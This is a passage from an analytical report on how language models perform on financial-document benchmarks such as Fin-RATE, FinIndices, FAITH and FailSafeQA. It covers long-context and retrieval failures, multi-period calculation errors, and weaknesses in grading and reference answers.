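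The models are old as well. The researchers ran GPT-4o in May 2025, and the strongest of the others was Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Turning on Qwen3-14B's reasoning raised its overall F1 from 27% to 43%, so current reasoning models would probably do much better.

### How much newer models help

Newer and larger models perform better on long documents. At 128,000 tokens, the largest open model Liu and Liu tested still responded to the disclosure by 3.4 points, about as much as their main model did at 2,000. A stronger commercial model's response fell by about half over the same range. The newest models in the ATLAS tests, such as GPT-5.5, are older than the current leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may lose less performance on long documents than these studies suggest.

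CorpFin could measure the effect of length directly because it tests models on each question with three amounts of text: only the necessary pages, about 80 pages, or as much of the agreement as fits in the context window. In early 2025, DeepSeek R1 scored 63.1% overall and 58.4% with the longest text, according to Vals AI. If the overall score is a simple average of the three versions, R1 averaged about 65.5% on the two shorter ones, roughly seven points higher than on the longest.

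By August 2026 the best overall score was 73.19%, from Claude Opus 5. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off. The overall score doesn't show how much length still matters, but if R1's seven points are typical, length is probably not the main obstacle. Some questions call for an opinion, such as whether a definition of EBITDA is unusual, and these can be hard even when there is only one page to read.

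Long outputs remain a problem for at least some recent models. In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) gave open models long lists of records to process one by one, as a clerk would with a ledger. Accuracy fell by 62.8% on average as the combined input and output grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 55% of records right at the longest length and completed only 17% of documents without an error. The researchers turned reasoning off or down, and an agent could write a short program to do many of these tasks.

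### Whether search avoids the problem

*DEEPCHART* (2026) offers some evidence that long texts cause errors, in which case software can help by sending the model less text. Models extracted data from filings to draw charts. Adding text from around the relevant tables changed their scores little, but with full annual reports the average F1 for extraction fell from 0.385 to 0.167. The full-report test had only 50 tasks, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

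*FinSAgent* (2026) compared the two approaches on the FinanceBench question set. A model that received the whole annual report got 44.8% of answers fully correct. Its average mark for correctness was 2.98, compared with 3.32 for FinSAgent, a system that plans several searches before answering. The developers were testing their own system, but FinanceBench should favour the full-report approach, since the evidence for an answer is usually in a single filing. *Hierarchical Reranking for Scalable Financial RAG System* (2026) takes a middle course, limiting the context to 64,000 tokens after its developers' own tests.

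Retrieval also has trouble with near-duplicates, because a passage about 2023 revenue matches a question about 2024 revenue almost perfectly. For standard items, software can read tags instead of searching the text, since US companies file their main figures in machine-readable form. *LEDGER* uses these tags to check about 30 figures for each company and year. But a loan agreement's definition of debt has no tag. A search for the debt limit may return the page with the 3.5 cap and miss the page, perhaps a hundred pages earlier, that counts leases as debt. The model then gives the wrong answer even though its context is short and clean.

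The risk grows when a question involves several filings, as in *Fin-RATE* (2026), because each filing adds another search that can fail.

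## Comparing companies and years: Fin-RATE

Checking whether a company is within a debt limit requires several of its reports, and judging whether its debt is unusually high also requires reports from its competitors. *Fin-RATE* tests both kinds of work. Researchers from three universities and Goldman Sachs presented the benchmark at the KDD data-mining conference in 2026. Its 7,500 questions draw on 2,472 US filings by 43 companies from 2020 to 2025. A third of the questions concern a single passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years.

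A single-passage question comes with about 800 words on average. A question comparing companies needs five or six passages, which total about 43,700 words. A question about several years needs about three passages, which total 35,700 words.

### Writing and marking the questions

A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the questions and the reference answers. For single-passage questions, it worked directly from the text, with guidance on what to cover in each type of filing, such as financial ratios in annual reports and cash flow in quarterly ones. For questions comparing companies or years, it first summarised each company's or year's section, then wrote questions from the summaries.

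DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B then checked every answer against the filings, and the researchers dropped any question that either model flagged. People reviewed the rest one by one and recalculated the numbers. The researchers used another prompt to reduce each reference answer to three to five key points that a correct answer must contain.

One question is about how Eagle Materials and Veracyte described the effects of COVID-19 in their risk disclosures for 2020. The correct answer is that Eagle described a possible, indirect effect through weaker construction, while Veracyte described an actual, direct one through postponed medical procedures. Answering this is much closer to an analyst's work than answering a multiple-choice question. The pairing is odd, though, because Eagle sells building materials and Veracyte sells medical tests, and Fin-RATE says it compares companies only within the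 same industry.

Three model judges (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) compare each answer with the key points and give it one of four labels. A correct answer covers every key point and contradicts none. A partial answer leaves out something important, and an incorrect one contradicts the reference. A failure is empty or off-topic. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, so partial answers do not count toward it.

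### Scores with the right passages

Fin-RATE first tested 17 models with gold context, so none of them had to search. The table shows the accuracy of six of these models in percent, the average of all 17, and the score of human experts.

| | One passage | Several companies | Several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search | 42.96 | 43.64 | 43.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.56 | 28.88 | 32.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.92 | 13.52 | 19.72 |
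| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.20 | 12.72 | 16.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.12 | 3.08 | 8.24 |
| Fin-R1 | 57.48 | 3.32 | 9.72 |
| Average of 17 models | 28.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |
| Human experts | 92.40 | 82.68 | 85.88 |

Fin-R1, a small model tuned for finance, has the best single-passage score but fails the other two tasks almost completely. GPT-5 leads the models on both, though it scores about 40 points below the human experts.

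*Fin-RATE*'s main finding is that accuracy falls when a task involves several documents. The average drops by 18.6 percentage points for company comparisons and by 14.4 for questions about several years. But GPT-5's accuracy doesn't drop, and GPT-4.1 loses 9.7 and 6.3 points, almost exactly what the human experts lose. For the 14 models other than GPT-5 and the two versions of GPT-4.1 (with and without web search), the average falls from 26.4% to 5.2% for company comparisons and 9.9% for multi-year questions.

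Many of the weaker models sometimes gave no usable answer. Across all 17 models, the rate of these failures rose from 1.4% on single-passage questions to 23% on company comparisons and 16% on questions covering several years. These increases were roughly as large as the drops in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 gave no usable answer to one single-passage question and to 1,517 of the 2,500 comparisons. The comparisons supply over 50 times as much text as the single-passage questions, so some of these models may have been unable to handle the length, even if they could compare companies.

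The pattern is repeatable. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on a fifth of the questions, using the benchmark's own judges. Qwen3-14B scored 26.4% on single passages, 1.6% on comparisons between companies and 5.8% on questions covering several years, each within 0.2 percentage points of its original score. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, which was not in the original test, scored 34.0%, 4.6% and 11.6% on the same three tasks.

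The extra documents made GPT-5 less reliable, even though its accuracy stayed flat. Its incorrect answers rose from 15% on single passages to 29% on company comparisons and 24% on questions covering several years, while its partial answers became less common. Human experts gave incorrect answers at most 2.5% of the time. On single passages, GPT-5's mistakes were mostly omissions, but with more documents it more often said something false. Such errors are harder to notice, because a false comparison looks like a finished answer, whereas a reader can often tell that a memo leaves something out.

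Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors would probably do better. GPT-5 came out four months after GPT-4.1 and scored 15 points higher on company comparisons and 11 points higher on questions covering several years, but only four points higher on questions about single passages. Web search is unlikely to explain the gain, since it slightly lowered GPT-4.1's score.

### How strict the marking is

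The gap between models and human experts depends heavily on whether partial answers count. If they did, GPT-5 would score 84% on questions about single passages, 71% on company comparisons and 75% on questions spanning several years. Requiring an answer to cover every key point works like all-pass scoring. If each question had four key points, a model that covered each one 81% of the time, independently, would get only 43% of answers fully correct.

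DeepSeek-V3.2's result suggests that the grading partly rewards completeness. The model wrote the single-passage questions and their reference answers, yet only 20% of its answers to them were graded correct and another 63% partially correct. The prompt for writing the reference answers asked for a comprehensive answer with specific data and step-by-step calculations. Models taking the test don't see the list of key points, and the prompt for company comparisons tells them to output only the final answer. A brief, accurate reply can therefore get no credit.

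Some key points are also subjective. One question is about how the hotel-software company Agilysys changed its products between 2019 and 2020, and one of the key points is that the company renamed some of them. An analyst could reasonably leave that out. But human experts got more than 80% of the answers fully correct in every group, so arbitrary key points can explain only part of the models' shortfall.

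The marking is lenient in another respect. The judges are told to use only the reference answer and key points, and to penalise only direct contradictions, so they can't catch a figure that a model invents on a matter the reference doesn't cover. An analyst would have to check that figure against the filing before using it.

The choice of judges could also bias the scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote and filtered the questions and then marked the answers, which could favour answers that resemble its own, although its low score gives little sign of that. GPT-5's role matters more. Fin-RATE combines the three judges' verdicts in a weighted average, with 5 for correct, 3 for partial, 1 for incorrect and 0 for failure. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 70% of the weight on single passages, and GPT-5 has 74% on the other two tasks.

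Suppose GPT-5 marks a company comparison correct and the other two judges mark it incorrect. The weighted score is 0.74 × 5 + 0.26 × 1 = 3.96, which rounds to 4 and counts as correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 can outweigh the other two in the same way on single passages. So the deciding judge depends on the task, and GPT-5 decides the scores of its own answers in the two groups where it does much better than the other models.

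Human marking gives the result some support. The researchers chose the weights to match human marking of 4,500 sampled questions, and the combined verdicts agreed with people about 89% of the time on single passages and 90% on the other tasks. However, that agreement covers answers from several models, so it could hide a bias toward one of them. A model could also be biased against its own answers. In the CFA tests by Shetty and colleagues, GPT-4.1 marked its own answers lower than a human did. Having people mark GPT-5's answers separately would be the direct way to settle the question.

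### Right figures, wrong years

*Fin-RATE* sorts mistakes into 13 types in four groups. Three types concern search, and four concern what the model generates, including invented facts, self-contradiction and failure to combine evidence. Another four are financial errors in rounding, units, time periods and calculation. The last two are misunderstanding the question and losing track of a long context.

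In company comparisons, the most common problem was an invented or wrong attribute of a company, with 22,885 cases among 42,500 answers. In questions covering several years, over a third of the errors came from misreading the question. Models often described each year in turn instead of saying how something had changed. Using the wrong period made up only about 5% of errors there, though that was more than in the other two groups. These counts are rough because an error type is counted if any one of the three judges reports it.

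In one Fin-RATE example, a model had to track the share of a company's revenue from a region. The share fell from 70% in 2022 to 65% in 2023, but the model swapped the two figures and reported a rise. In another, a model compared the cash positions of two companies, Cadiz and Houston. It credited Cadiz with Houston's improvement and mixed 2021 data into an analysis of 2020, so it missed Cadiz's decline.

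People make this mistake too. The abstract of *Fin-RATE* swaps the two average falls in accuracy, so the larger one is attached to questions about several years instead of company comparisons.

A swap like this could change the answer to the loan question. Suppose a model adds last year's half-year figure of $190 million to the annual $400 million and subtracts this year's $220 million, instead of the reverse. EBITDA comes to $370 million instead of $430 million, and the debt ratio including leases rises from 3.4 to 4.0. The company then appears to have breached its limit of 3.5, even though every figure in the calculation comes from the filings.

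Asking the model to check its work may not help, because a check that only looks for the figures in the source will find them. Guo and colleagues divided each complete answer into required facts, then compared drafts before and after revision on three financial benchmarks, including Fin-RATE. A general instruction to verify and revise recovered 8.1% of the facts that the draft had missed or got wrong, but introduced errors or omissions in 6.7% of those it had right.

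Let m be the share of required facts that a draft misses, f the share of those that revision recovers, and d the share of correct facts that revision damages. The expected gain from revision is mf − (1 − m)d, which is positive only when m is greater than d/(f + d). With the average figures above, revision will on average make a draft worse if the draft misses less than about 45% of the required facts.

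Their own method first estimates whether a draft is worth repairing, then directs the model to a particular sentence, row or column and limits what it may change. This recovered 14.6% of the missed facts and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones. That is a much better balance of repairs to damage, but about 85% of the original errors and omissions remain. The models were small, and a stronger one might find more of its own mistakes.

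### When the model has to search

Fin-RATE also tested four models with retrieval on 500 questions from each group, giving them the five passages that search software ranked highest out of 15,311. Accuracy never reached 27%. GPT-5 had the best result on each task, shown below with its gold-context scores, in percent.

| | Human experts | GPT-5, right passages | GPT-5, best search |
|---|---|---|---|
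| One passage | 92.4 | 43.0 | 26.2 |
| Several companies | 82.7 | 43.6 | 10.8 |
| Several years | 85.9 | 43.5 | 18.8 |

The comparison is not exact because the search tests left out company and multi-year questions that needed more than five passages. This should have made the tests easier, so searching may reduce performance more than the comparison shows.

The search methods were standard. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. Embedding search turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In some versions, a second model then reorders the results.

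Recall at ten is the share of the needed passages that appear among the first ten results. The paper's formula instead counts a question as a success if any one needed passage appears, but its figures for questions that need several passages fit only the share. Word matching had the best recall for questions about single passages and about several years, at about 45% and 44%. For company comparisons, the best recall was 9.73%, with embeddings trained on financial text. Those ten results contained an average of fewer than 0.5 needed passages, when the question required five or six.

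Word matching works well when the question contains a distinctive term, such as a year. It found passages from the right year 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the financial embeddings. Embeddings work better when two companies describe the same risk in different words. They returned evidence from more than one company in 23.8% of comparisons, compared with 10.4% for word matching. When the search finds only one of the companies, the model has to guess the other half or leave the comparison unanswered.

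Near-duplicate passages also make search harder. *FinRank* (Mansouri, Saad and colleagues, 2026) tested how well search software could tell the right passage from wrong ones. Accuracy was 13.0 to 20.5 points lower when the wrong passages were carefully chosen near misses instead of random passages. Financial training did not guarantee better search, since one finance-adapted embedding model scored 9.7 points below plain word matching.

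### Search failures and reading failures

Fin-RATE concludes that search is the main bottleneck, because the same models do much better with gold context. Its comparison is too generous to that view. It sets the best single-passage score, 57.48%, against search results below 27%, but the 57.48% belongs to Fin-R1, which scored at most 10.8% when it had to search.

GPT-5's results are more mixed. When given the right passages, it scores 39 points below the human experts on company comparisons, and it loses another 33 when it has to search for them. The two gaps are 42 and 25 points on questions covering several years, and 49 and 17 on questions about single passages. Search lowers the scores substantially, especially on comparisons, but the larger part of the shortfall remains even with the right passages. Much of that part comes from incomplete answers, so search would account for a greater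 share of the shortfall under more lenient marking.

Recall can also make search look worse than it is. If GPT-5 answered 43% of single-passage questions correctly when it had the needed passage and none when it didn't, it would score about 14% with its best search method. It actually scored 26.2%. Companies repeat information across filings, so some passages counted as wrong probably contained the answer. GPT-5 may also have known some answers from training.

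Finding more of the needed passages did not always lead to better answers either. On questions covering several years, GPT-5 scored highest, at 18.8%, with a mixture of word matching and embeddings. Word matching alone found more of the needed passages, but GPT-5 scored 12.4% with it. On questions about single passages, the same mixture led to 356 failures in 500 answers. A firm choosing search software would need to test the final answers as well as the passages the software finds.

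Training search models on near misses, passages with one detail wrong, is one possible remedy. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) describes a model trained this way. The figure was for the wrong period in 38.2% of the passages, for a different measure (such as gross instead of net income) in 29.5%, and for another company in 21.1%. The trained model reached a recall at ten of 91.5%.

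The system behind that result trained on 8,281 pairs of questions and evidence from FinQA, which is the size of the entire dataset. If that number is right, the training data included FinQA's test questions, and a score on those questions would partly reflect memory. Each FinQA question also concerns one page from one company, so the score is weak evidence of how well the system can find six passages from several companies.

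Even perfect search would only bring GPT-5 back up to about 43%, its score when given the gold context. To score higher, the model has to match each figure to the right company and period and include everything the question requires.

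## Calculating from full financial statements: FinIndices

To calculate a debt ratio from tables, a model has to find a few figures among hundreds, work out which period each one covers and combine them correctly. FinIndices, which Tong and colleagues released in July 2026, tests this on full financial statements. The leading models get about four in five individual figures right when they are given the formula. They get far fewer right when they have to complete whole tables without it. But many of the benchmark's answers may be wrong outside the part that experts checked, so some of its results are hard to interpret.

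### How a model receives a table

A model receives a table as one line of text, usually the headers first and then one row after another, instead of the two-dimensional layout a person sees. *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes this order formally. In a table with m columns, a cell in row i comes i × m cells after its header. On a balance sheet with three columns and 80 rows, the last figure is therefore 240 cells after the header that gives its date, but right next to the figure for the other date.

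*Beyond Linearization* (2026) gives an example of a model taking an answer from the wrong column. Asked when the first departure took place, the model gave 3 January 2004, a date from the notes column. The correct answer was 27 February 2004, in the departure column.

A financial statement may also give its units only once, in a note such as "in thousands" above the table, and brackets often mark negative numbers. The Chinese companies in FinIndices publish two sets of statements, one consolidated (covering the whole group) and one for the parent company alone. The two sets share most of their row labels, but the figures differ.

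*LTEM* (Kim, Kang and Jung, 2026) measured how table layout affects the accuracy of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 1,089 artificial tables. The models answered 84.5% of questions correctly when the table had simple headers, 78.7% when it had merged cells and 73.5% when it had several levels of headers, such as quarters grouped under "Revenue". The tables with several header levels were also larger, but the models scored 85.8% on still longer tables made of stacked sections, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

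The text format made little difference. Five of the six formats averaged about 81%, while LaTeX, a typesetting language, averaged 77.7%, largely because one model did poorly with it. Many errors seem to involve units or notation, because accuracy was about 94% when the researchers compared only the numbers. Real tables were much harder. On 515 tables from Wikipedia and statistical reports, fewer than 30% of answers matched exactly, and only about half had matching numbers.

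Language models are worse at adding up a column than at looking up one entry, especially in a large table. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) tested older, mostly small models. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on sums fell from 54.5% with 1,000 tokens of tables to 14.8% with 8,000, though it still got 64% of simple lookups right at the longer length. Shuffling the columns, which leaves the data unchanged, cut Llama 3.1's accuracy on sums from 41% to 30%. *Benchmarking Table Comprehension in the Wild* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar contrast in annual reports, where models located facts fairly well but struggled with multi-step calculations.

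Newer models also do worse on large spreadsheets. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 24 spreadsheets of private equity investments, with invented figures in realistic layouts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall accuracy, 82.4%. The average across ten model set-ups was 86.2% on the easiest file and 48.6% on the largest, which covered 152 companies in eight funds. The ten included GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose context window was too small for six of the files, but leaving it out would raise the 48.6% average to 54% at most.

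Models also make sign errors. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), the small model Ministral 3 8B solved 72% of financial calculations, but every time it miscalculated a change, it had dropped the minus sign, for example by turning −11.30 into 11.30. An analyst who copied that figure into a memo would report a decrease as an increase.

### Invented values: FAITH

A model can also produce a figure that contradicts the tables it was given. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by hiding figures in sentences from the 2024 annual reports of 453 large US companies. Models had to restore each figure from the tables and the neighbouring sentences. Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% of the 2,406 figures correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%.

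Weaker models often got the scale wrong, writing "$150" for "$150 million". Llama 3.3 70B scored 37.0%, and correcting this one type of error would have raised its score to 57.7%.

One hidden figure was the price a property fund paid for a 90% interest in a venture. The venture had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million, much of it borrowed. A table listed another investor's 18.1% share of the debt as $7.2 million, which implies total debt of just under $40 million. That leaves about $22.4 million of equity, and 90% of it is $20.2 million. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro gave this correct answer. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the shopping centre's full price and answered $55.9 million.

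FAITH has only 18 questions that need several steps or three or more measures, too few to measure how well models handle them. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 15 of them right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 11 and GPT-4.1 got six. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) cites FAITH as evidence that top models fall from 95.6% on simple lookups to near 0% on such calculations. But 95.6% is Claude Sonnet 4's overall score, and only weaker models scored near zero.

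FAITH may also overstate the accuracy of the top three models, because it kept a question in its main set only if all three judged it answerable. The effect is probably small, because the three models scored between 89.7% and 95.0% on a separate set of 300 figures that human experts had judged answerable.

### What FinIndices asks

FinIndices supplies complete financial statements, averaging 16,202 tokens, whereas FAITH supplies only one section of each annual report, about 13,000 characters on average. The 68,307 questions in FinIndices cover 829 listed companies and 384 financial indicators, such as free cash flow and return on assets. Some questions require a single value, while others require a whole table, with an average of 7.75 values and a maximum of 20.

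The researchers, most of them from Alibaba, made the questions harder by adding unneeded reports for neighbouring periods and by leaving out some reports that the calculation requires. When a required report is missing, the model should answer that it has insufficient information.

In one such question, the model has to calculate how much a company's operating cash flow grew in the fourth quarter of 2023. The annual report gives about 105.9 million yuan for 2023 and 4.6 million for 2022. To get the fourth-quarter figures, the model would have to subtract the first nine months' cash flow from each annual total, but the nine-month reports are missing. A model that compares the annual totals instead gets growth of 2,196.5%, which is correct for the full year but not for the fourth quarter.

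FinIndices uses all-pass scoring for tables. If V is the set of required values and P is the set of numbers in the model's table, the score is

S = ∏ 1(g ∈ P), multiplied over every g in V,

where 1(g ∈ P) equals 1 if the value g appears in the model's table and 0 if it doesn't. One missing value makes the whole product zero. In one example, Gemini got four of five indicators right and received no credit.

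The formula is also lenient about where values appear, because it checks only that each one is somewhere in the table. A model that swaps the figures for 2023 and 2024 still gets full marks, although an analyst reading the table would get the trend backwards.

### Two calculations that go wrong

Many FinIndices questions depend on the fact that interim reports give cumulative figures. A third-quarter income statement often covers the first nine months of the year, so the analyst has to subtract to get other periods. Suppose a company reports the following revenue:

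| Period | Revenue, $ million |
|---|---|
| Nine months to September 2026 | 840 |
| Six months to June 2026 | 540 |
| Full year 2025 | 1,000 |
| Nine months to September 2025 | 700 |
| Six months to June 2025 | 460 |

Trailing-twelve-month (TTM) revenue uses the same formula as EBITDA in the loan question: 840 + 1,000 − 700 = $1,140 million. A model that takes the latest annual figure answers $1,000 million, and one that subtracts the wrong interim figure, this year's 540, answers $1,300 million.

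Calculating a single quarter's growth from cumulative figures takes two subtractions. Third-quarter revenue is 840 − 540 = 300 this year and 700 − 460 = 240 last year, so it grew by 25%. Comparing the nine-month figures instead gives 20%, which looks just as plausible.

Mixing stocks and flows causes a different kind of error. Inventory turnover, the number of times a company sells and replaces its inventory in a period, is the cost of goods sold (a flow) divided by inventory (a stock). Since inventory changes during the year, FinIndices uses the average of the opening and closing balances. If goods sold cost $600 million and inventory rises from $100 million to $140 million, turnover is 600/120 = 5.0. Dividing by the closing balance instead gives 4.3.

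A model can also make mistakes when converting turnover to days. FinIndices uses 360 days for a full year and 180 for a half. At a turnover of 5.0 for the year, goods stay in stock for 360/5 = 72 days. If turnover in the next half-year is 2.0, the answer is 180/2 = 90 days, but a model that uses 360 again gets 180. In the loan question, the same confusion between half-year and full-year figures would mean dividing June's net debt of $1,290 million by half a year's EBITDA, $220 million, which gives 5.9 instead of 3.0.

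Tong and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in real answers. One question was about how much a company's net assets had grown compared with the same date a year earlier. The balance sheet showed only the closing balance and the balance at the start of the year, so the model used the start-of-year balance and answered −3.25% instead of −4.22%. In another case, the model divided profit by closing assets instead of average assets and answered 1.208% instead of 1.217%.

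The second mistake is tiny, and the answer of 1.208% could pass on FinSheet-Bench, which accepts many numerical answers within 5% of the reference. Exact marking helps find faulty methods, but it can make the financial consequences of an error look worse than they are.

It can also be hard to tell why an answer is wrong. A model calculated a company's gross profit growth in one quarter as 202.25% instead of 58.49%. Tong and colleagues say it used last year's nine-month profit as the baseline, but a larger baseline would normally make growth look lower. In another of their examples, 202.25% is the correct growth in operating profit for what appears to be the same company and quarter, so the model may have reported operating profit growth instead.

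### Scores with and without the formula

The table shows the share of test questions each model got right, in percent. The test set has 483 single-value questions and 157 tables.

| Model | Single value, with formula | Table, with formula | Single value, no formula | Table, no formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.61 | 70.70 | 64.90 | 38.22 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.53 | 72.82 | 58.18 | 33.97 |
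| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.46 | 65.61 | 65.79 | 38.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.29 | 66.88 | 60.91 | 34.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.20 | 48.20 | 52.74 | 22.72 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 62.40 | 26.50 | 48.20 | 12.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 60.50 | 36.94 | 48.82 | 19.53 |
| Fin-R1 | 10.87 | 0.00 | 4.41 | 0.00 |

The top four models are too close to rank. With 157 tables, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and Qwen3.7-Max leads Gemini by only about three tables. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models. Fin-R1, which had the best single-passage score on Fin-RATE, got no tables right.

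Without the formula, Gemini scores about 15 points lower on single values and 32 points lower on tables. Tong and colleagues call this a knowledge bottleneck and conclude that models lack the accounting knowledge to derive the indicators themselves. In one example that supports this conclusion, a model asked for "net income from value changes" reported only "fair value change income", a loss of 245,236 yuan. The indicator also includes investment income, which turns the loss into a gain of about 2.9 million yuan.

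But some of the drop may come from ambiguity, because financial indicators often have several reasonable definitions. In the example above, an analyst who uses 365 days instead of 360 gets an inventory period of 73 days instead of 72, and FinIndices would mark that wrong. Without a formula, the model has to guess which definition the researchers chose. In a table, a single mismatch loses all the credit, which could help explain why the drop is so much larger there.

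In either case, an analyst's software should give the model the loan agreement's definition of EBITDA instead of relying on what the model learned in training. The model can still make mistakes, as one did when it left out a subtraction that the supplied formula required.

Training Qwen3.5-35B on 6,301 worked solutions from Gemini also helped somewhat. Its score without formulas rose from 47.9% to 56.5% on single values and from 15.3% to 19.1% on tables, a gain of six tables.

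### Are tables harder than single values?

Tong and colleagues also argue that models face a structural bottleneck, because producing a table takes up so much of their reasoning capacity that they make mistakes they wouldn't make on a single value. Gemini's drop from 79.61% to 70.70% doesn't establish this, because a table gives the model several values to get wrong, so its score should be lower even if producing a table didn't impair its reasoning.

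If Gemini got each value right 79.61% of the time, independently, it would complete only about 17% of tables with 7.75 values (0.7961^7.75), much lower than 70.70%. To reach 70.70%, it would need about 95.6% accuracy per value.

But errors within a table probably cluster. A typical table has about four indicators for two periods each. Suppose Gemini were as accurate on each table value as on the single-value questions (79.61%). If it always got the two values for an indicator both right or both wrong, it would complete about 40% of tables correctly (0.7961⁴). It would reach 79.61% only if the values in each table were all right or all wrong. Its actual score is close to that upper limit, so table values are probably easier for it than the single-value questions, perhaps because the tables ask for simpler indicators.

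The results by type of question also fit poorly with a general loss of reasoning. On questions about time periods, Gemini completed 42 of 49 tables correctly (86%), but scored 75% and 59% in the two corresponding groups of single-value questions. GPT-5.4 completed 44 of the 49 tables correctly and scored 68% and 58% on the single values. Most of the drop came from questions whose main difficulty was matching stocks with flows, where Gemini fell from 85% on single values to 64% on tables. The groups are small, but a general loss of reasoning should have lowered the scores in all of them.

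The researchers' direct evidence consists of examples in which Gemini calculated an indicator correctly when asked for it alone but incorrectly as part of a table. However, the two calculations were for different companies, so the one in the table may just have been harder. A better test would also ask for every value in a table one at a time, using the same company and reports.

The argument is more convincing for smaller models. Qwen3.5-35B scores slightly higher than GLM-5.2 on single values but about ten points lower on tables. In one example, a small model put its figures in the wrong format and misplaced the decimal point, writing −1,936.82 instead of −19,368.16.

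### The gap between audited and unaudited questions

A much larger gap in the results has nothing to do with the kind of question. The researchers divided FinIndices into training, development and test sets, and describe an expert audit only for the test set. All the leading models score about twice as high on the audited tables as on the unaudited ones. These are their scores on tables with the formula supplied, in percent:

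| Model | Training set | Development set | Audited test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.50 | 26.57 | 70.70 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 35.10 | 26.57 | 72.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.90 | 22.84 | 66.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.46 | 23.08 | 65.61 |

On single values, Gemini scores 66.29% on the training set, 69.05% on the development set and 79.61% on the test set.

The most likely explanation is that many of the unaudited answers are wrong. This is an inference from the scores, and Tong and colleagues don't draw it. If the training and test questions are equally hard, and a wrong reference answer never matches the model's answer, then about 49% of the reference answers in the training set are correct for tables (34.50/70.70) and about 83% for single values (66.29/79.61). An error rate of 17% per value could easily make half the tables wrong, since each has several values.

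Differences in sampling could explain some of the gap. The researchers tested the models on 13,299 of the 67,307 training questions, a selection they call balanced but don't fully describe. But a different mix of the four question types can't explain the whole gap, because Gemini scored at least 63% on tables of every type in the test set. The training tables could still be harder in some other way, such as covering more periods.

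The audit also cut the number of questions from 684 to 640. The researchers dropped those on which the experts reached no majority and some of those that couldn't be answered. Even if all 44 had been tables that Gemini got wrong, its test score would have been 55%, still well above 34.50%. The researchers don't report how many answers the experts corrected, a number that would help settle the matter.

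At least one of the benchmark's worked examples appears to contain a label error. The task is to find a company's operating expenses over the trailing twelve months. The paper correctly calculates the three parts, in yuan, as 5,510,492, 39,066,876 and −5,392,502. They add up to 39,184,867, or 3,918.49 in units of ten thousand, but the reference answer is 3,606.24. The paper mentions "netting adjustments" without saying what they are. A model that followed the supplied formula would answer 3,918.49 and receive no credit.

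The audited answers are more reliable, but some may still be wrong. The three experts agreed on 484 questions and split two to one on another 171, so on average an expert agreed with the majority about 91% of the time. If professionals are generally about that consistent in judging these calculations, a score of 80% is closer to human performance than it looks. FinIndices doesn't include a human score for direct comparison.

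### Leaving the arithmetic to software

Ravnik and colleagues suggest having the model find the figures in a document and ordinary software do the calculations. This should prevent arithmetic slips and dropped minus signs, provided the model reads the signs correctly.

The original reference answers in FinIndices came from software that extracted the required lines from the statements and applied a fixed formula. If about half the unaudited tables really are wrong, exact arithmetic did little to protect them from errors in choosing the lines or the formula.

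Asking a model to check the statements isn't a dependable safeguard either. Panda gave models the statements of 43 large US companies, some with an inserted error, and a list of relationships to check. Nine of the 14 models that completed the test raised false alarms on 95% to 100% of the clean statements. One model raised none and caught every inserted error, but its detection rate fell to 79% when Panda rounded the figures as real reports do.

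## Faulty and incomplete inputs: FailSafeQA and RealFin

The statements in FinIndices are clean, and most of its questions have an answer. An analyst's inputs are often worse. A loan agreement may be poorly scanned, or someone may have uploaded the wrong company's report.

A model should be able to answer despite noise such as spelling mistakes and badly scanned characters, because the answer is usually still in the text. But if the agreement that sets the debt limit is missing, the model can't determine the limit and should report what is missing. A model that fills every gap with a likely guess will handle noise well, but it will also guess when the information it needs is missing.

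### Six changes to a request

FailSafeQA, released in February 2025, tests both faulty and incomplete inputs. In *Expect the Unexpected*, Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) wrote 220 requests about US annual reports shortened to about 25,000 tokens. Most requests are questions, but 17% ask for a piece of writing, such as a blog post. The researchers then made six changes, or perturbations, to each request.

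| Change | What the model receives | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Typos and wrongly split or merged words | Answer |
| Incomplete question | A few search terms instead of a sentence | Answer |
| Lay wording | "make more money" instead of "revenue increase" | Answer |
| Scanning errors | A report with up to 10% of its characters corrupted | Answer |
| Missing document | No report at all | Point out that the report is missing |
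| Irrelevant document | A report that doesn't cover the question | Point out the mismatch |

A model judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rates each response from 1 to 6, and a rating of 4 or more counts as acceptable. Robustness (R) is the share of requests for which the model gives an acceptable answer to the original and to all four versions that still have an answer. This is all-pass scoring across five versions. Grounding (G) is the share of acceptable responses when the document is missing or irrelevant. The combined score is

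C = (1 + β²)RG / (β²G + R).

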